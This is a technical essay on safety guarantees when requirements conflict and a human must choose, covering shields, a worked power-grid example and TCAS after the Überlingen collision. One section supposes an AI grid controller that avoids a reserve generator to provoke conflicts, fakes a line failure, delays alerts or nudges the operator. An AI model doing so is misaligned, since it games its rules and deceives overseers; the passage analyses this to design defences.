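Nuclear engineers use human reliability analysis (HRA) to include human error in their risk assessments. A summary of one method, *SPAR-H*, gives a base rate of one error in 100 for diagnosis, which includes working out the right response, and one in 1,000 for carrying out a known procedure. Analysts multiply these rates by factors for circumstances such as the time available, stress and complexity. Boring and Blackman explain that the method has eight such factors, most of which raise the error rate or leave it unchanged, though some can also lower it.

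Choosing which requirement should yield seems closer to diagnosis than to following a procedure, so the base error rate is a hundred times too high for the invented target, even before the analyst adjusts for the emergency. If stress doubled that rate and complexity multiplied it by five, the foreman would decide wrongly one time in 10, and the mine would have a failure every 10,000 hours.

The estimates are also uncertain. For *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its partners compared the predictions of many HRA methods with the performance of real crews in a nuclear plant simulator in Norway. According to *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, the spread between the predictions and the results was "close to three digits", which presumably means a factor approaching 1,000. Predictions were too low in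 one case and too high in another, and a lack of clear guidance had led analysts to take different approaches. With an error of even a factor of 100, a foreman predicted to make one wrong decision in 10,000 could actually make one in 100.

The simulator study covered control-room actions in scenarios that reflect the typical use of emergency procedures. Crew errors in an unforeseen conflict are likely to be harder to predict, since the crew has no procedure for choosing which requirement to give up. The NRC has since developed a method called IDHEAS, which aims to reduce the differences between analysts, but its error probabilities come from a structured panel's estimates. In a related method, the NRC treats decision-making as a separate function that can fail, alongside others such as detection and understanding. This would help an analyst distinguish a foreman who misreads the gas sensor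 from one who reads it correctly and makes a bad choice.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a wrong decision. In a control room, the emergency procedure usually provides a standard. When requirements conflict, calling the foreman's decision wrong implies that he should have given up the other requirement. If the designers can say in advance which requirement to give up, they can build that choice into the controller and don't need the foreman to make it. Otherwise, they have no clear way to score his decisions. Hindsight will settle some cases, such as when a methane reading turns out to have been false, but reasonable people may still disagree about others. An error rate is therefore most meaningful for conflicts that least need human discretion.

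### Modelling the operator's workload and fatigue

People perform worse when they are tired or busy, which even a well-measured average would hide. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) models both effects probabilistically. In the model, a drone surveys a road network and mostly flies itself, while an operator steers its camera and chooses its route at three of the six places it has to visit. The model counts how many camera tasks the operator has done, and the workload at each task is equally likely to be low or high.

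In one version, the operator captures a good image with probability 0.9 when the workload is low and 0.8 when it is high. After ten tasks, fatigue multiplies both figures by 0.7, so the average chance of a good image falls from 85% to about 60%. If the image is bad, the drone has to circle again. The algorithm accounts for all this in finding the flight plan with, for example, the shortest expected mission time.

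Feng and colleagues say that their numbers are fictional, though the general trends come from research on human performance. They cite one study in which people's response rates on a monitoring task began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70–80% of the initial rate. Errors with a camera are different from bad decisions about a mine, but the same calculation shows how sensitive a guarantee could be to fatigue. If a rested foreman is right 99% of the time, and fatigue multiplies that rate by 0.7, he will be right about 69% of the time. With one conflict per 1,000 hours, failures would then occur about once every 3,300 hours.

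A second version of the model assumes less about route choices. It treats the operator as an opponent, and the best flight plan is the one that performs best in the worst case. A completely free operator could send the drone round the same three places forever and never let it visit all six. Feng and colleagues therefore add a probability that the operator leaves the choice of route to the drone. For a shorter mission to three places, the expected time is around 3,500 units if the operator never leaves the choice to the drone and always makes the worst choices, compared with about 400 for the fastest plan when the operator's choices have fixed probabilities.

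An "admissible operating region" lies between these extremes. It is a set of probability distributions that the operator's choices may follow. A larger region makes the plan more robust but usually slower, and the guarantee holds only if the operator's behaviour stays within the region. The designers could also exclude some choices altogether, but something would then have to enforce that restriction on the operator.

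More recent work tries to base such assumptions on better predictions of behaviour. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that predicts a range of outcomes and checks the requirements against the whole range. Dong and colleagues apply it to insulin pumps, where a patient's meals are a source of uncertainty. If blood glucose should stay above 70 mg/dL and the prediction is between 40 and 65, the predicted shortfall is 5 to 30 mg/dL, and the controller reduces insulin. When the range is so wide that glucose might become either too low or too high, the controller checks for low glucose first and again reduces insulin. The order of the checks is in effect a priority rule set in advance. Dong and colleagues tested the method only in simulators.

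Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, return to reactive synthesis but give the controller a model of the driver. They start with a detailed simulation of how a person perceives and decides while following another car. A learning algorithm tests the simulated driver's responses and summarises them in a model with 13 states, and a synthesis tool then looks for a controller that is safe with this driver. The resulting guarantee holds if the human behaves as the model predicts. The model always gives the same response to the same series of inputs, so it doesn't capture how drivers vary. Hajnorouzi and colleagues have not yet tested it on real people, and their case study did not use the step meant to correct the model when it is wrong.

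Their controller first gives the driver a hint, then overrides the driver and brakes if the danger becomes critical. Li and colleagues rejected this kind of override, but it works in this scenario because braking satisfies the safety requirement that the driver is about to break. The mine's controller has no equivalent action when methane and high water occur together.

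## Letting a human choose from options verified in advance

Engineers could let the human choose only from options the engineers have already checked, instead of handing over unrestricted control as Li and colleagues do. The human would still decide which requirement yields, and a smaller guarantee would hold whichever option the human picked. The mathematics comes from research on controlling factories and on keeping learning software safe. Applying it to a person settling a conflict between requirements is an inference from that research.

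### Supervisors and shields

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham laid the foundations in the 1980s with supervisory control theory, which describes a machine by the sequences of events it can produce. A supervisor observes the events and can disable some of them, such as starting a pump, but not others, such as methane entering a mine. It cannot force any event to happen. The engineers specify which sequences are legal. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* reduced the search for a supervisor to finding the largest set of legal sequences that uncontrollable events cannot turn into illegal ones. This gives the least restrictive supervisor, which disables an event only if it could no longer guarantee a legal sequence after that event. The operator can choose freely among the remaining events.

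Engineers can also build a separate supervisor for each requirement. But *Secure Recovery Procedure for Manufacturing Systems using Synchronizing Automata and Supervisory Control* (2020) explains that supervisors that never get the system stuck individually may still do so together. In the mine, the supervisor for the gas requirement would disable "pump on" and the one for the water requirement would disable "pump off", so neither action would be allowed.

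Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, applied a similar idea to hardware too complex to verify. Their shield is a small component that monitors a system's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break one of a few critical properties. In one example, the system controls traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The main controller may respond to pedestrians, traffic flow and the weather, but the shield enforces only three properties: the two roads never have green lights together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes directly from one road to the other. If the controller turns both lights green, the shield turns at least one red. Engineers then only need to certify the shield, or the procedure that produces it.

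That shield corrects an output after the system has chosen it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) also describes a shield that acts before the choice. At every step, it gives a learning algorithm a list of safe actions to choose from. To compute the list, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the controller and its environment as opponents in a game, as in reactive synthesis. (*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2017) sets out a formal connection between the two fields.) Alshiekh and colleagues find the set of situations from which the controller can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. The list contains every action that is sure to keep the system within this set.

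Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, while between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. If the valve opened at 94 litres, another 6 litres could flow in before it was allowed to close, filling the tank. The shield therefore removes "open" from the list when the level is above 93 litres.

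Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the list is never empty and that the system stays safe whichever listed action the algorithm picks. The proof relies on a cautious model of the environment but not on how good the algorithm is, so even an algorithm that had learned to seek an overflow could not cause one.

### From a learning algorithm to a person

That proof doesn't require the chooser to be software, so a person could choose from the list instead. But a person may not be able to pick an action at every step, as a learning algorithm does, because people need time to decide and may not answer at all. When requirements conflict, a shield that enforced the full specification would also have an empty list. The engineers therefore have to build the shield for the core specification and verify what happens while the person is deciding.

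Suppose that each state of the system records everything the checks need, including the time since a conflict began. The engineers look for a set W of states, including the starting state, in which the core specification holds. Outside conflicts, the verified controller must keep the system in W. For every conflict state in W that the system can reach, the engineers must show four things:

1. The permitted list contains at least one option.
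2. Every option on the list leads only to states in W, under every behaviour in the world model, and names the requirements that yield.
3. Until a deadline, waiting also leads only to states in W.
4. If the human has not answered by the deadline, the system takes a default action, which is itself on the list.

Now suppose the system is in W. If there is no conflict, the controller keeps it there. If there is one, the human either picks a permitted option, takes more time or lets the deadline pass, and each of these leads to another state in W. Since the system starts in W, it never leaves, and the core specification always holds. If h is any series of permitted choices and silences, and e is any behaviour in the world model, then

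for all h and all e, the run produced by h and e satisfies the core specification.

This argument adds waiting and a default action to the one made by Alshiekh and colleagues. Deadlines don't need a new theory either, because *Supervisory control of timed discrete-event systems* (Brandin and Wonham, 1994) extended least restrictive supervisors to systems with timing.

While a system waits for a human to choose, it only has to satisfy the core specification. For example, a mine controller that waits with the pump off is already breaking the water requirement. If the core specification limits how far the water may rise, the deadline for the choice has to come before the water reaches that limit.

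The proof covers every option the foreman might choose, just as a driverless car's proof can cover each of a pedestrian's possible movements. This is possible only because the list of options is limited. The foreman's error rate, which would be hard to measure, is therefore irrelevant to the core specification.

This approach requires engineers to have a good model and to find in advance every conflict state the system can reach. Delgrange (2026) argues in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that shields and related methods rest on strong assumptions. Some need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, and others don't scale to large problems.

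### Checking a list for a power grid

In an invented example of the check, a power grid serves a town where a hospital needs 20 MW and districts A and B need 40 MW each, for a total of 100 MW. One of the lines into the town fails, which reduces the available supply to 80 MW. The full specification requires all three customers to receive what they need without overloading the lines, which is now impossible. The core specification requires the hospital to receive its full 20 MW and allows the load to exceed the available supply for at most 15 minutes, because the lines could overheat after that.

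The permitted list has three options:

| Option | Hospital | District A | District B | Total load | What yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut A by 20 MW | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 | Full supply to A |
| Cut B by 20 MW | 20 | 40 | 20 | 80 | Full supply to B |
| Cut each by 10 MW (default) | 20 | 30 | 30 | 80 | Full supply to A and B |

Each option serves the hospital in full and brings the load down to 80 MW. Cutting off the hospital would also reduce the load to 80 MW, but it is excluded because it breaks the core specification. The operator has 10 minutes to choose before the default applies. If switching takes at most five minutes, even a last-minute choice will end the overload within 15 minutes. The hospital has power throughout, so waiting is also safe.

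The check has to hold for every level of demand in the world model. If demand in district A could rise by 5 MW after the cut, the load would reach 85 MW and might stay there. The engineers could prevent this by writing the options as caps on what each district can draw.

The operator still has a real decision to make, because neither the core specification nor the proof ranks the possible outcomes. The default breaks two requirements, but each district loses only a quarter of its power. Each of the other options breaks only one requirement, but one district loses half its power.

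Now suppose the supply falls to 15 MW. The hospital alone needs 20 MW, so even cutting off both districts would leave an overload. The list of verified options is empty, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee therefore depends on the supply never falling below 20 MW. At exactly 20 MW it would still hold, but the operator would have nothing to decide, because the only option would be to cut off both districts. The engineers could write a smaller core specification for this case, for example that the intensive care unit keeps its power, but it would also fail if the supply fell low enough.

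An alternative is to write new requirements when the old ones become impossible to meet. Delgrange imagines a warehouse delivery robot that finds a corridor blocked. A language model rewrites the specification and generates a new world model. A verifier then checks the result, and if it reports errors, the language model tries again. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda. Such a system might cope with situations that nobody had listed, but its verifier could not establish whether people would accept the new requirements. Rewriting and checking them would also take time, so the grid would still need a safe way to operate in the meantime.

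### How automatic controllers handle the same problem

Model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, has automatic counterparts to the permitted list. Suppose a car that plans three seconds ahead is driving towards a cliff. A plan may keep it on the road for those three seconds but leave it going too fast to stop, and a moment later no safe plan is left. A controller has recursive feasibility if, whenever it has an acceptable plan now, it will have one at the next step under every disturbance in its model.

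Engineers usually achieve this by accepting only plans that end in a state from which a simple backup controller could satisfy the constraints indefinitely. For the car, such a state might be standing still before the cliff. If nothing disturbs the car, it always has an acceptable next plan, which is the rest of the old plan followed by one step of the backup controller. If disturbances are possible, the plan needs safety margins.

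Recursive feasibility corresponds to the requirement that the permitted list is never empty. The automatic controller needs only one good plan because it makes the choice itself, but every option on a permitted list must be good because the human may pick any of them.

Slack variables deal with constraints that cannot all hold. They allow the controller to miss a soft constraint by some amount, the slack, in return for a penalty. On the grid, let s_A and s_B be the shortfalls in the two districts in MW. The hospital's supply and the 80 MW limit stay strict, and the controller minimises

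w_A s_A + w_B s_B, subject to s_A + s_B ≥ 20,

where the weights w_A and w_B represent how bad it is to leave each district short. If w_A is smaller, the controller cuts A by 20 MW, and if w_B is smaller, it cuts B by 20 MW. If it minimises s_A² + s_B² instead, it cuts each by 10 MW. The three options on the operator's list thus correspond to three ways of weighing the shortfalls. Engineers who fix the weights beforehand have written an ex ante priority rule, while a permitted list lets the operator choose after the line has failed.

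The form of the penalty also affects whether the controller gives up a requirement unnecessarily. If the penalty is proportional to the shortfall and the weights are large enough, the controller uses slack only when it has to. A squared penalty is almost zero for a very small shortfall, so the controller might leave a district slightly short to save fuel, even when the lines could carry the full load.

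### Permitted choices that turn out badly

Every option on the permitted list still cuts power to at least one district, so none meets the full specification. The proof shows only that the hospital keeps its supply and the lines don't overheat.

A permitted choice may also be unwise. Suppose many people in district A depend on medical equipment at home, while district B is mostly offices that have closed for the night. Cutting A by 20 MW would be a terrible decision, even though it is on the list. The engineers could remove that option if they knew about the patients in advance, but they may not know who will be at home on a given night. An operator might be able to find out, which is a good reason to leave the decision to a person, and the list limits the damage if the operator doesn't find out.

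Some options are acceptable once but harmful when repeated. If a line fails every evening for a month and the operator cuts district A's supply each time, every decision is permitted, but the district has a month of shortages. Repeated waiting can also become dangerous. The lines stay hot for some time after an overload, so if a second failure soon follows the first, waiting another 10 minutes could damage them.

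The remedy is to include the relevant history in the state. The grid's state could record the temperature of the lines and how long each district has been short of power, and the core specification could limit both. The water-tank shield's state similarly records how long the valve has kept its setting, because closing the valve may be allowed after three seconds but not after one.

History is harder to handle when the core specification allows a small probability of failure. Two options may each be within the limit but exceed it together. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, also prove that no shield for this kind of limit can always guarantee safety while allowing every safe policy. ("MDP" stands for Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions with uncertain results.)

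In their example, a system moves to one of two places with equal probability. In each place, one action leads to certain failure, and the overall probability of failure must not exceed 50%. A policy may therefore take the risky action in one place but not in both. If the shield allows the risky action in both places, a policy that always takes it will certainly fail. But if the shield blocks it in one place, it also restricts a policy that would have avoided it in the other. Whether an option is acceptable for a human operator can therefore depend on what they would have chosen in a conflict that never happened.

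Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by requiring more from the chooser. Their shield keeps a violation budget, the probability of failure that the system may still incur. Along with each action, the chooser assigns a budget to each possible next state. The shield allows the action only if the worst-case expected value of the next budget is no larger than the current budget.

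Suppose the operator may cause a blackout with a probability of at most 1%, and sending power through an old cable carries a 0.6% risk. A blackout counts as a budget of 1, so if y is the budget that remains when the cable holds, then

0.006 + 0.994y ≤ 0.01,

which makes y about 0.4%. The operator cannot use the cable again, because using it twice would bring the total risk to about 1.2%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that their shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one. This holds even when the designers know only a set of possible values for each probability. But a person could hardly divide a budget among thousands of possible futures during a power cut. The engineers would probably have to set a cautious division beforehand, which would exclude some safe choices.

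Engineers should also be careful about improving the list during an emergency. Heck and colleagues show that updating a shield after every step can permit an unsafe policy, even though each version of the shield is safe. They avoid this by updating only between runs. The grid's list can still change as the supply changes, but the rule that generates it should probably stay the same until the incident is over.

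Even a shield that works as intended leaves the risk that its designers chose to accept. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test in which a simulated agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents had a few accidents, while an agent without a shield kept having them throughout training. Estimates of the risk may also be wrong, and the guarantees in *ProSh* (2025) depend on how accurately a learned component makes those estimates.

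### Enforcing the list

The proof assumes that the operator cannot act outside the list. A screen with three buttons doesn't ensure this if the operator can also telephone a substation and have someone disconnect the hospital. Every decision the operator makes has to pass through the shield before it reaches the switches.

In another version of the shield by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield replaces any unsafe action the learning algorithm proposes. A human operator who ordered one cut and got another could easily lose track of what the grid was doing. It seems better to refuse the order and explain why, as long as the countdown to the default action continues.

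The interface must also check an option again when the operator selects it. Suppose the supply drops from 80 to 60 MW while the operator is reading the list. Cutting district A by 20 MW would now leave the load 20 MW too high. If the operator then selects this cut, the system has to reject it and show a new list, even though the option was safe when it was first shown.

Strict enforcement can be dangerous if the world model is wrong, because then every option on the list may be unsafe. In *Safe AI for CPS* (cyber-physical systems), Fulton and Platzer address this with two monitors. One checks whether the system's surroundings are behaving as the model predicts, and the other identifies which actions are proven safe. While the predictions hold, a learning algorithm may choose only from those actions. If a prediction fails, the algorithm may choose any action, and a refined version of the method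 rewards it for returning to conditions the model describes.

The same rule could apply to an operator, who could override the list only when the first monitor showed that the model had failed. The guarantee would no longer apply at that point anyway. In a conflict that the model correctly predicts, such as the failed line, the operator would have to choose from the list. This would allow human judgement when the model fails, without giving up the core specification whenever requirements conflict. However, the guarantee would also depend on the monitor detecting errors in the model quickly enough.

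### Conflicts that the system causes

A permitted list allows a weaker specification to apply during conflicts, so a system could obtain that weaker specification by steering into a conflict. Ordinary shields don't have this problem because they always enforce the same specification.

Suppose an AI runs the grid and its training rewards low costs. The town has a reserve generator that is expensive to keep ready but could make up for a failed line. If the AI leaves it off, the next line failure will produce a conflict between requirements. The operator then chooses which district loses power, and the core specification still holds. Without breaking any rule, the AI has saved money by giving up a requirement it could have met.

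The proof therefore also has to show that the system avoids conflicts when it can. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik et al., 2025) provides a method for part of this. Its shields protect a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. The method computes a controller for each possible safety requirement in advance and combines the relevant ones when the robot sees what is around it. With 10 requirements, it needs 10 controllers instead of one for each of the 1,024 possible combinations. In the experiments, preparing the controllers took a few minutes, and combining them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step.

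Combining the controllers can reveal a conflict. In a small example, the robot can satisfy either of two requirements, but in one state every move that satisfies one breaks the other. The algorithm removes this state and any move that could lead to it, then repeats this until every remaining state has a safe move. The shield therefore restricts the robot's moves early enough to keep it from reaching the conflict. This is close to recursive feasibility.

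For the grid, let F be the set of states from which the controller can meet the full specification under every behaviour in the world model. The proof should show that a system in F stays in F. But if two lines could fail on the same night and the generator can replace only one, no controller can be sure of serving everyone. F is then empty, and even an AI that never starts the generator would pass this test.

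The engineers would then have to compare probabilities. Let c(π) be the probability of a conflict under policy π. They could require

c(π) ≤ c_min + ε,

where c_min is the lowest probability that any available policy can achieve. Suppose that the daily chance of a conflict is 1% with the generator off and 0.1% with it ready, which is the lowest the grid can achieve. If ε is 0.05%, the AI has to keep the generator ready. A smaller ε leaves less room for deliberate conflicts but may make the grid more expensive to run, so choosing it is another judgement about acceptable risk.

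The system also needs a safe way to return to the full specification. Corsi and colleagues face a similar problem when the robot's requirements change, because its current position may not be safe under the new shield. They treat everything the robot cannot see as dangerous and keep the old shield until a new one covers its position. After the line is repaired, the grid should likewise keep enforcing the core specification until the controller can meet the full one again. Reconnecting both districts too early could cause another overload.

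A separately verified shield, rather than the AI, should detect the conflict, start the operator's response timer and present the options. If the AI's report were enough to establish a conflict, the AI could falsely claim that a line had failed and obtain the weaker specification without causing a real conflict. If the default action suited its objective, it could also delay the alert until the operator had no time to respond. Even with the shield, the AI might influence the operator by making one option look better than the others. This could not break the core specification, because the proof covers every option on the list, but it could determine which district loses power.

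## Aircraft collision avoidance when two instructions conflict

Most airliners have nothing that can refuse a pilot's order to climb or descend, unlike the invented power grid, where a shield can refuse an order that isn't on the permitted list. When two instructions conflict in the air, regulators rely on pilots to follow a priority rule. Aviation provides real evidence about such rules, including a collision that happened while the rule was unclear and radar records of how pilots have behaved since.

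### How TCAS chooses an advisory

Large aircraft carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as the last layer of protection, after flight planning and controllers' instructions. TCAS first issues a traffic alert, which helps the pilots look for the other aircraft. If a collision seems likely, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

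TCAS chooses an advisory in two steps. First, it projects both aircraft forward from their present velocities and selects whichever direction, climb or descent, would leave the larger vertical gap at their closest point. It then picks the gentlest advisory in that direction that still gives the minimum separation, which is 400 feet in an example by Katz and colleagues. If both aircraft carry TCAS, they can exchange their chosen directions over a data link so that one climbs and the other descends.

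All of this depends on an assumption about how the pilot responds. The standard model, as described in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017), assumes that the pilot waits 5 seconds and then accelerates vertically at 0.25g. If a second advisory changes the first, it assumes a delay of 2.5 seconds and an acceleration of 0.35g. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) criticises this fixed model as a major weakness of TCAS, because real pilots often behave differently.

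### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels and a Tupolev 154 was carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were flying at about 36,000 feet under the control of Zurich. They collided near the German town of Überlingen, and all 71 people on board died. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders, TCAS data, radar and radio recordings:

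| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert |
| 21:34:49 | | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | Advisory to descend | The pilot starts to descend; advisory to climb |
| 21:34:58 | The pilot starts to descend | |
| 21:35:03 | | The controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | Advisory to increase the descent | |
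| 21:35:19 | The crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller | |
| 21:35:24 | | Advisory to increase the climb |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict three seconds after the first advisory, when the copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The pilot at the controls pulled back slightly and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated his instruction, and two seconds later the pilot pushed the nose down again. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was at their 2 o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was on their left. He had no report of the Boeing's descent until 13 seconds before the collision.

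BFU identified two immediate causes: air traffic control noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the advisory. It also blamed the rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had published regulations on TCAS that national authorities, the manufacturer and airlines turned into their own instructions. BFU found the result "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* also reports that ICAO's ambiguity had led regulators and equipment manufacturers to interpret the procedure differently. The crew therefore had only seconds to decide which instruction should yield once the two conflicted.

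This conflict was easier to resolve than the one in the mine because, although the two instructions were incompatible, the requirement behind both, that the aircraft stay apart, could still be met. The TCAS advisory should take precedence because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft, whereas the controller had instructed only one of them. If every pilot had put the controller first, both aircraft would still have descended, the Tupolev on the controller's orders and the Boeing on its TCAS advisory, since the Boeing's crew had received no contrary instruction. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended.

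### The precedence rule and its exceptions

International rules now require pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre. They must tell the controller immediately if this takes them away from their clearance, and return to their assigned level once the danger has passed. *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*, guidance from IATA and EUROCONTROL, sets out this duty, drawing on ICAO's provisions. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) describes the same duty. *AIRHILT* (2025), a paper on detecting conflicts between aircraft, cites Überlingen as evidence that advisories must always take precedence over the controller.

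The rule that pilots must always follow a TCAS advisory has a few exceptions. OPSGROUP, an aviation information service, summarises ICAO's rule as requiring pilots to comply unless something more dangerous threatens the aircraft, such as terrain or a stall. In the United States, Londner and Moss explain, pilots may also decline an advisory if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep safely clear of it. Under the IATA and EUROCONTROL guidance, pilots should also follow their airline's own procedures, which may differ. TCAS is designed to issue no advisories at low altitude, so the rule doesn't apply there.

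The exceptions again leave some conflicts for the pilot to resolve in flight. If an advisory to descend would take an aircraft towards a mountain, two safety requirements conflict, and the pilot must judge which danger is greater. The American exception for visible traffic depends on the pilot correctly judging where the other aircraft is going. Half a minute before the collision, the Tupolev's navigator wrongly said that the Boeing would pass beneath them.

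### Proving that an advisory is safe

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. TCAS relies on many hand-written rules, and Katz and colleagues explain that changing one can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. ACAS X instead uses an alerting policy that designers compute by optimisation to balance safety against nuisance alerts. It also accounts for uncertainty about the aircraft's positions. The version meant to replace TCAS chooses from the same vertical advisories as TCAS.

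Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of ACAS X in 2015. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the theorem from their first model in this form:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

Here L is true when the current advisory will always be safe to follow, so that the pilot will need no further advisory. The term "init" contains simple starting conditions, and "nocol" means that the aircraft do not collide. The square brackets mean that "nocol" holds after every possible run of the program inside them, and the star allows that program to repeat any number of times. Each repetition has three steps:

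1. The system either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test L, or leaves the present one in place.
2. The aircraft takes on a vertical acceleration.
3. The two aircraft move.

The theorem therefore guarantees that aircraft will not collide if they start with a safe advisory and receive only safe ones. The reasoning resembles the argument for permitted lists, since the system starts in a safe set and each allowed step keeps it there. Keeping the current advisory is safe because L already guarantees that no other will be needed.

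The implicit version of L requires the aircraft to be far enough apart at every future moment. The explicit version describes the same region in a form that is presumably easier for a computer to check. The original proof used the implicit version, and *Refactoring-as-Propositions* shows that the result carries over to the explicit one.

The theorem covers the real ACAS X only where its advisories lie within L. The system's designers optimised a balance of several goals, which doesn't guarantee this for every advisory, so engineers have to check the advisories against L. An advisory outside L may still be sensible if the system can strengthen it in time, but it would need a different proof.

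### What the proof assumes about the pilot

The ACAS X models are safe only under certain assumptions, including one about the pilot's reaction time. A simplified example with the standard TCAS figures shows why this matters. Suppose a pilot waits d seconds and then accelerates at a until the aircraft is climbing at a rate v. Once it has reached that rate, the height gained t seconds after the advisory is

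h = v(t − d) − v²/(2a).

Two aircraft are flying level at the same height, 25 seconds from their closest point. One is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, while the other stays level. The climbing aircraft accelerates at 0.25g, or about 8 feet per second squared, until it reaches that rate. If the pilot responds after 5 seconds, the aircraft gains about 460 feet, more than the 400-foot minimum. If the pilot responds after 10 seconds, it gains only about 335 feet. The advisory meets the minimum for any delay up to about 7.4 seconds, so a designer who expects slower pilots has to make the system issue it earlier or ask for a steeper climb.

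A weak response can be worse than a late one. If the pilot reacts after 5 seconds but climbs at only 400 feet per minute, the aircraft gains about 130 feet. Londner and Moss define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, so this pilot would exceed the vertical threshold by about 30 feet.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes a different assumption of earlier proofs, that one actor makes all the decisions. It treats the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently. The pilot of the aircraft with ACAS X acts in good faith, while the intruder's pilot, perhaps out of confusion, may do things that make a collision more likely.

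At Überlingen, each aircraft was the other's intruder. A model like this could allow for the Tupolev's descent when used to check the Boeing's advisory, although there might be no safe advisory if the model allows the intruder too many maneuvers. It would not cover the Tupolev's own advisory, because that crew descended when the system told them to climb.

### How often pilots comply

An older study cited in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* found that pilots complied partially with 64% of advisories, moving in the right direction but too slowly or too gently. In another 23% of cases they moved in the opposite direction, though some may have been flying under visual rules. Larger studies have since used radar data. Londner and Moss examined 80,955 American encounters from 2008 to 2016. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski,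 2022) examined 1,176 first advisories from 12 months of European traffic, using data collected by 2020.

| Study | What counts as compliance | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Londner and Moss | A climb or descent of at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | 56% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, strict method | The required vertical rate after 8 seconds | 38% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, method that allows for pilot delay | The rate a standard pilot could have reached after 8 seconds | 55% |

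The strict method probably counts too many responses as opposite, as Michalski and Drozdowski suspect. If a pilot climbing at 2,100 feet per minute receives an advisory to level off and responds exactly as the standard model assumes, the aircraft will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after 8 seconds. The strict method may count this as an opposite response. The share of opposite responses is 34% under the strict method and 1% under the method that allows for delay, which IATA recommends that airlines use.

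The overall European figures also include advisories to level off, which pilots followed more often. For advisories to climb or descend, compliance never exceeded 33% under either method, even when Michalski and Drozdowski allowed 12 or 16 seconds. The American rate is higher partly because a climb of 400 feet per minute counts as compliance even when the advisory asks for 1,500. The share of American pilots who matched the standard model should therefore be lower than 56%.

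Failing to comply with an advisory is not always dangerous. Londner and Moss cite a study in which 51% of American advisories involved aircraft that were already safely separated by 500 feet. Many others occur when two aircraft approach parallel runways and the pilots may be able to see each other. But pilots also comply less often when an advisory would reverse their climb or descent. Only 29% complied in those cases, or 47% excluding parallel approaches. The Tupolev's crew faced a similar difficulty, since they had just begun to descend when they received the advisory to climb.

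Because of this pattern, multiplying the number of encounters by an average error rate would understate the collision risk. Londner and Moss simulated nearly 4 million encounters and found a higher risk when they estimated the chance of a pilot response separately for each encounter than when they used an average. Pilots tended to respond less often in the encounters that were most dangerous without TCAS.

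### A rule without enforcement

If a pilot responds too late or too weakly, the ACAS X theorem is still true but no longer applies to that encounter, though the aircraft may well miss each other anyway. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it. This is good evidence that the system saves lives, but it is an estimate of average risk. The theorem rules out a collision in every encounter that meets its assumptions.

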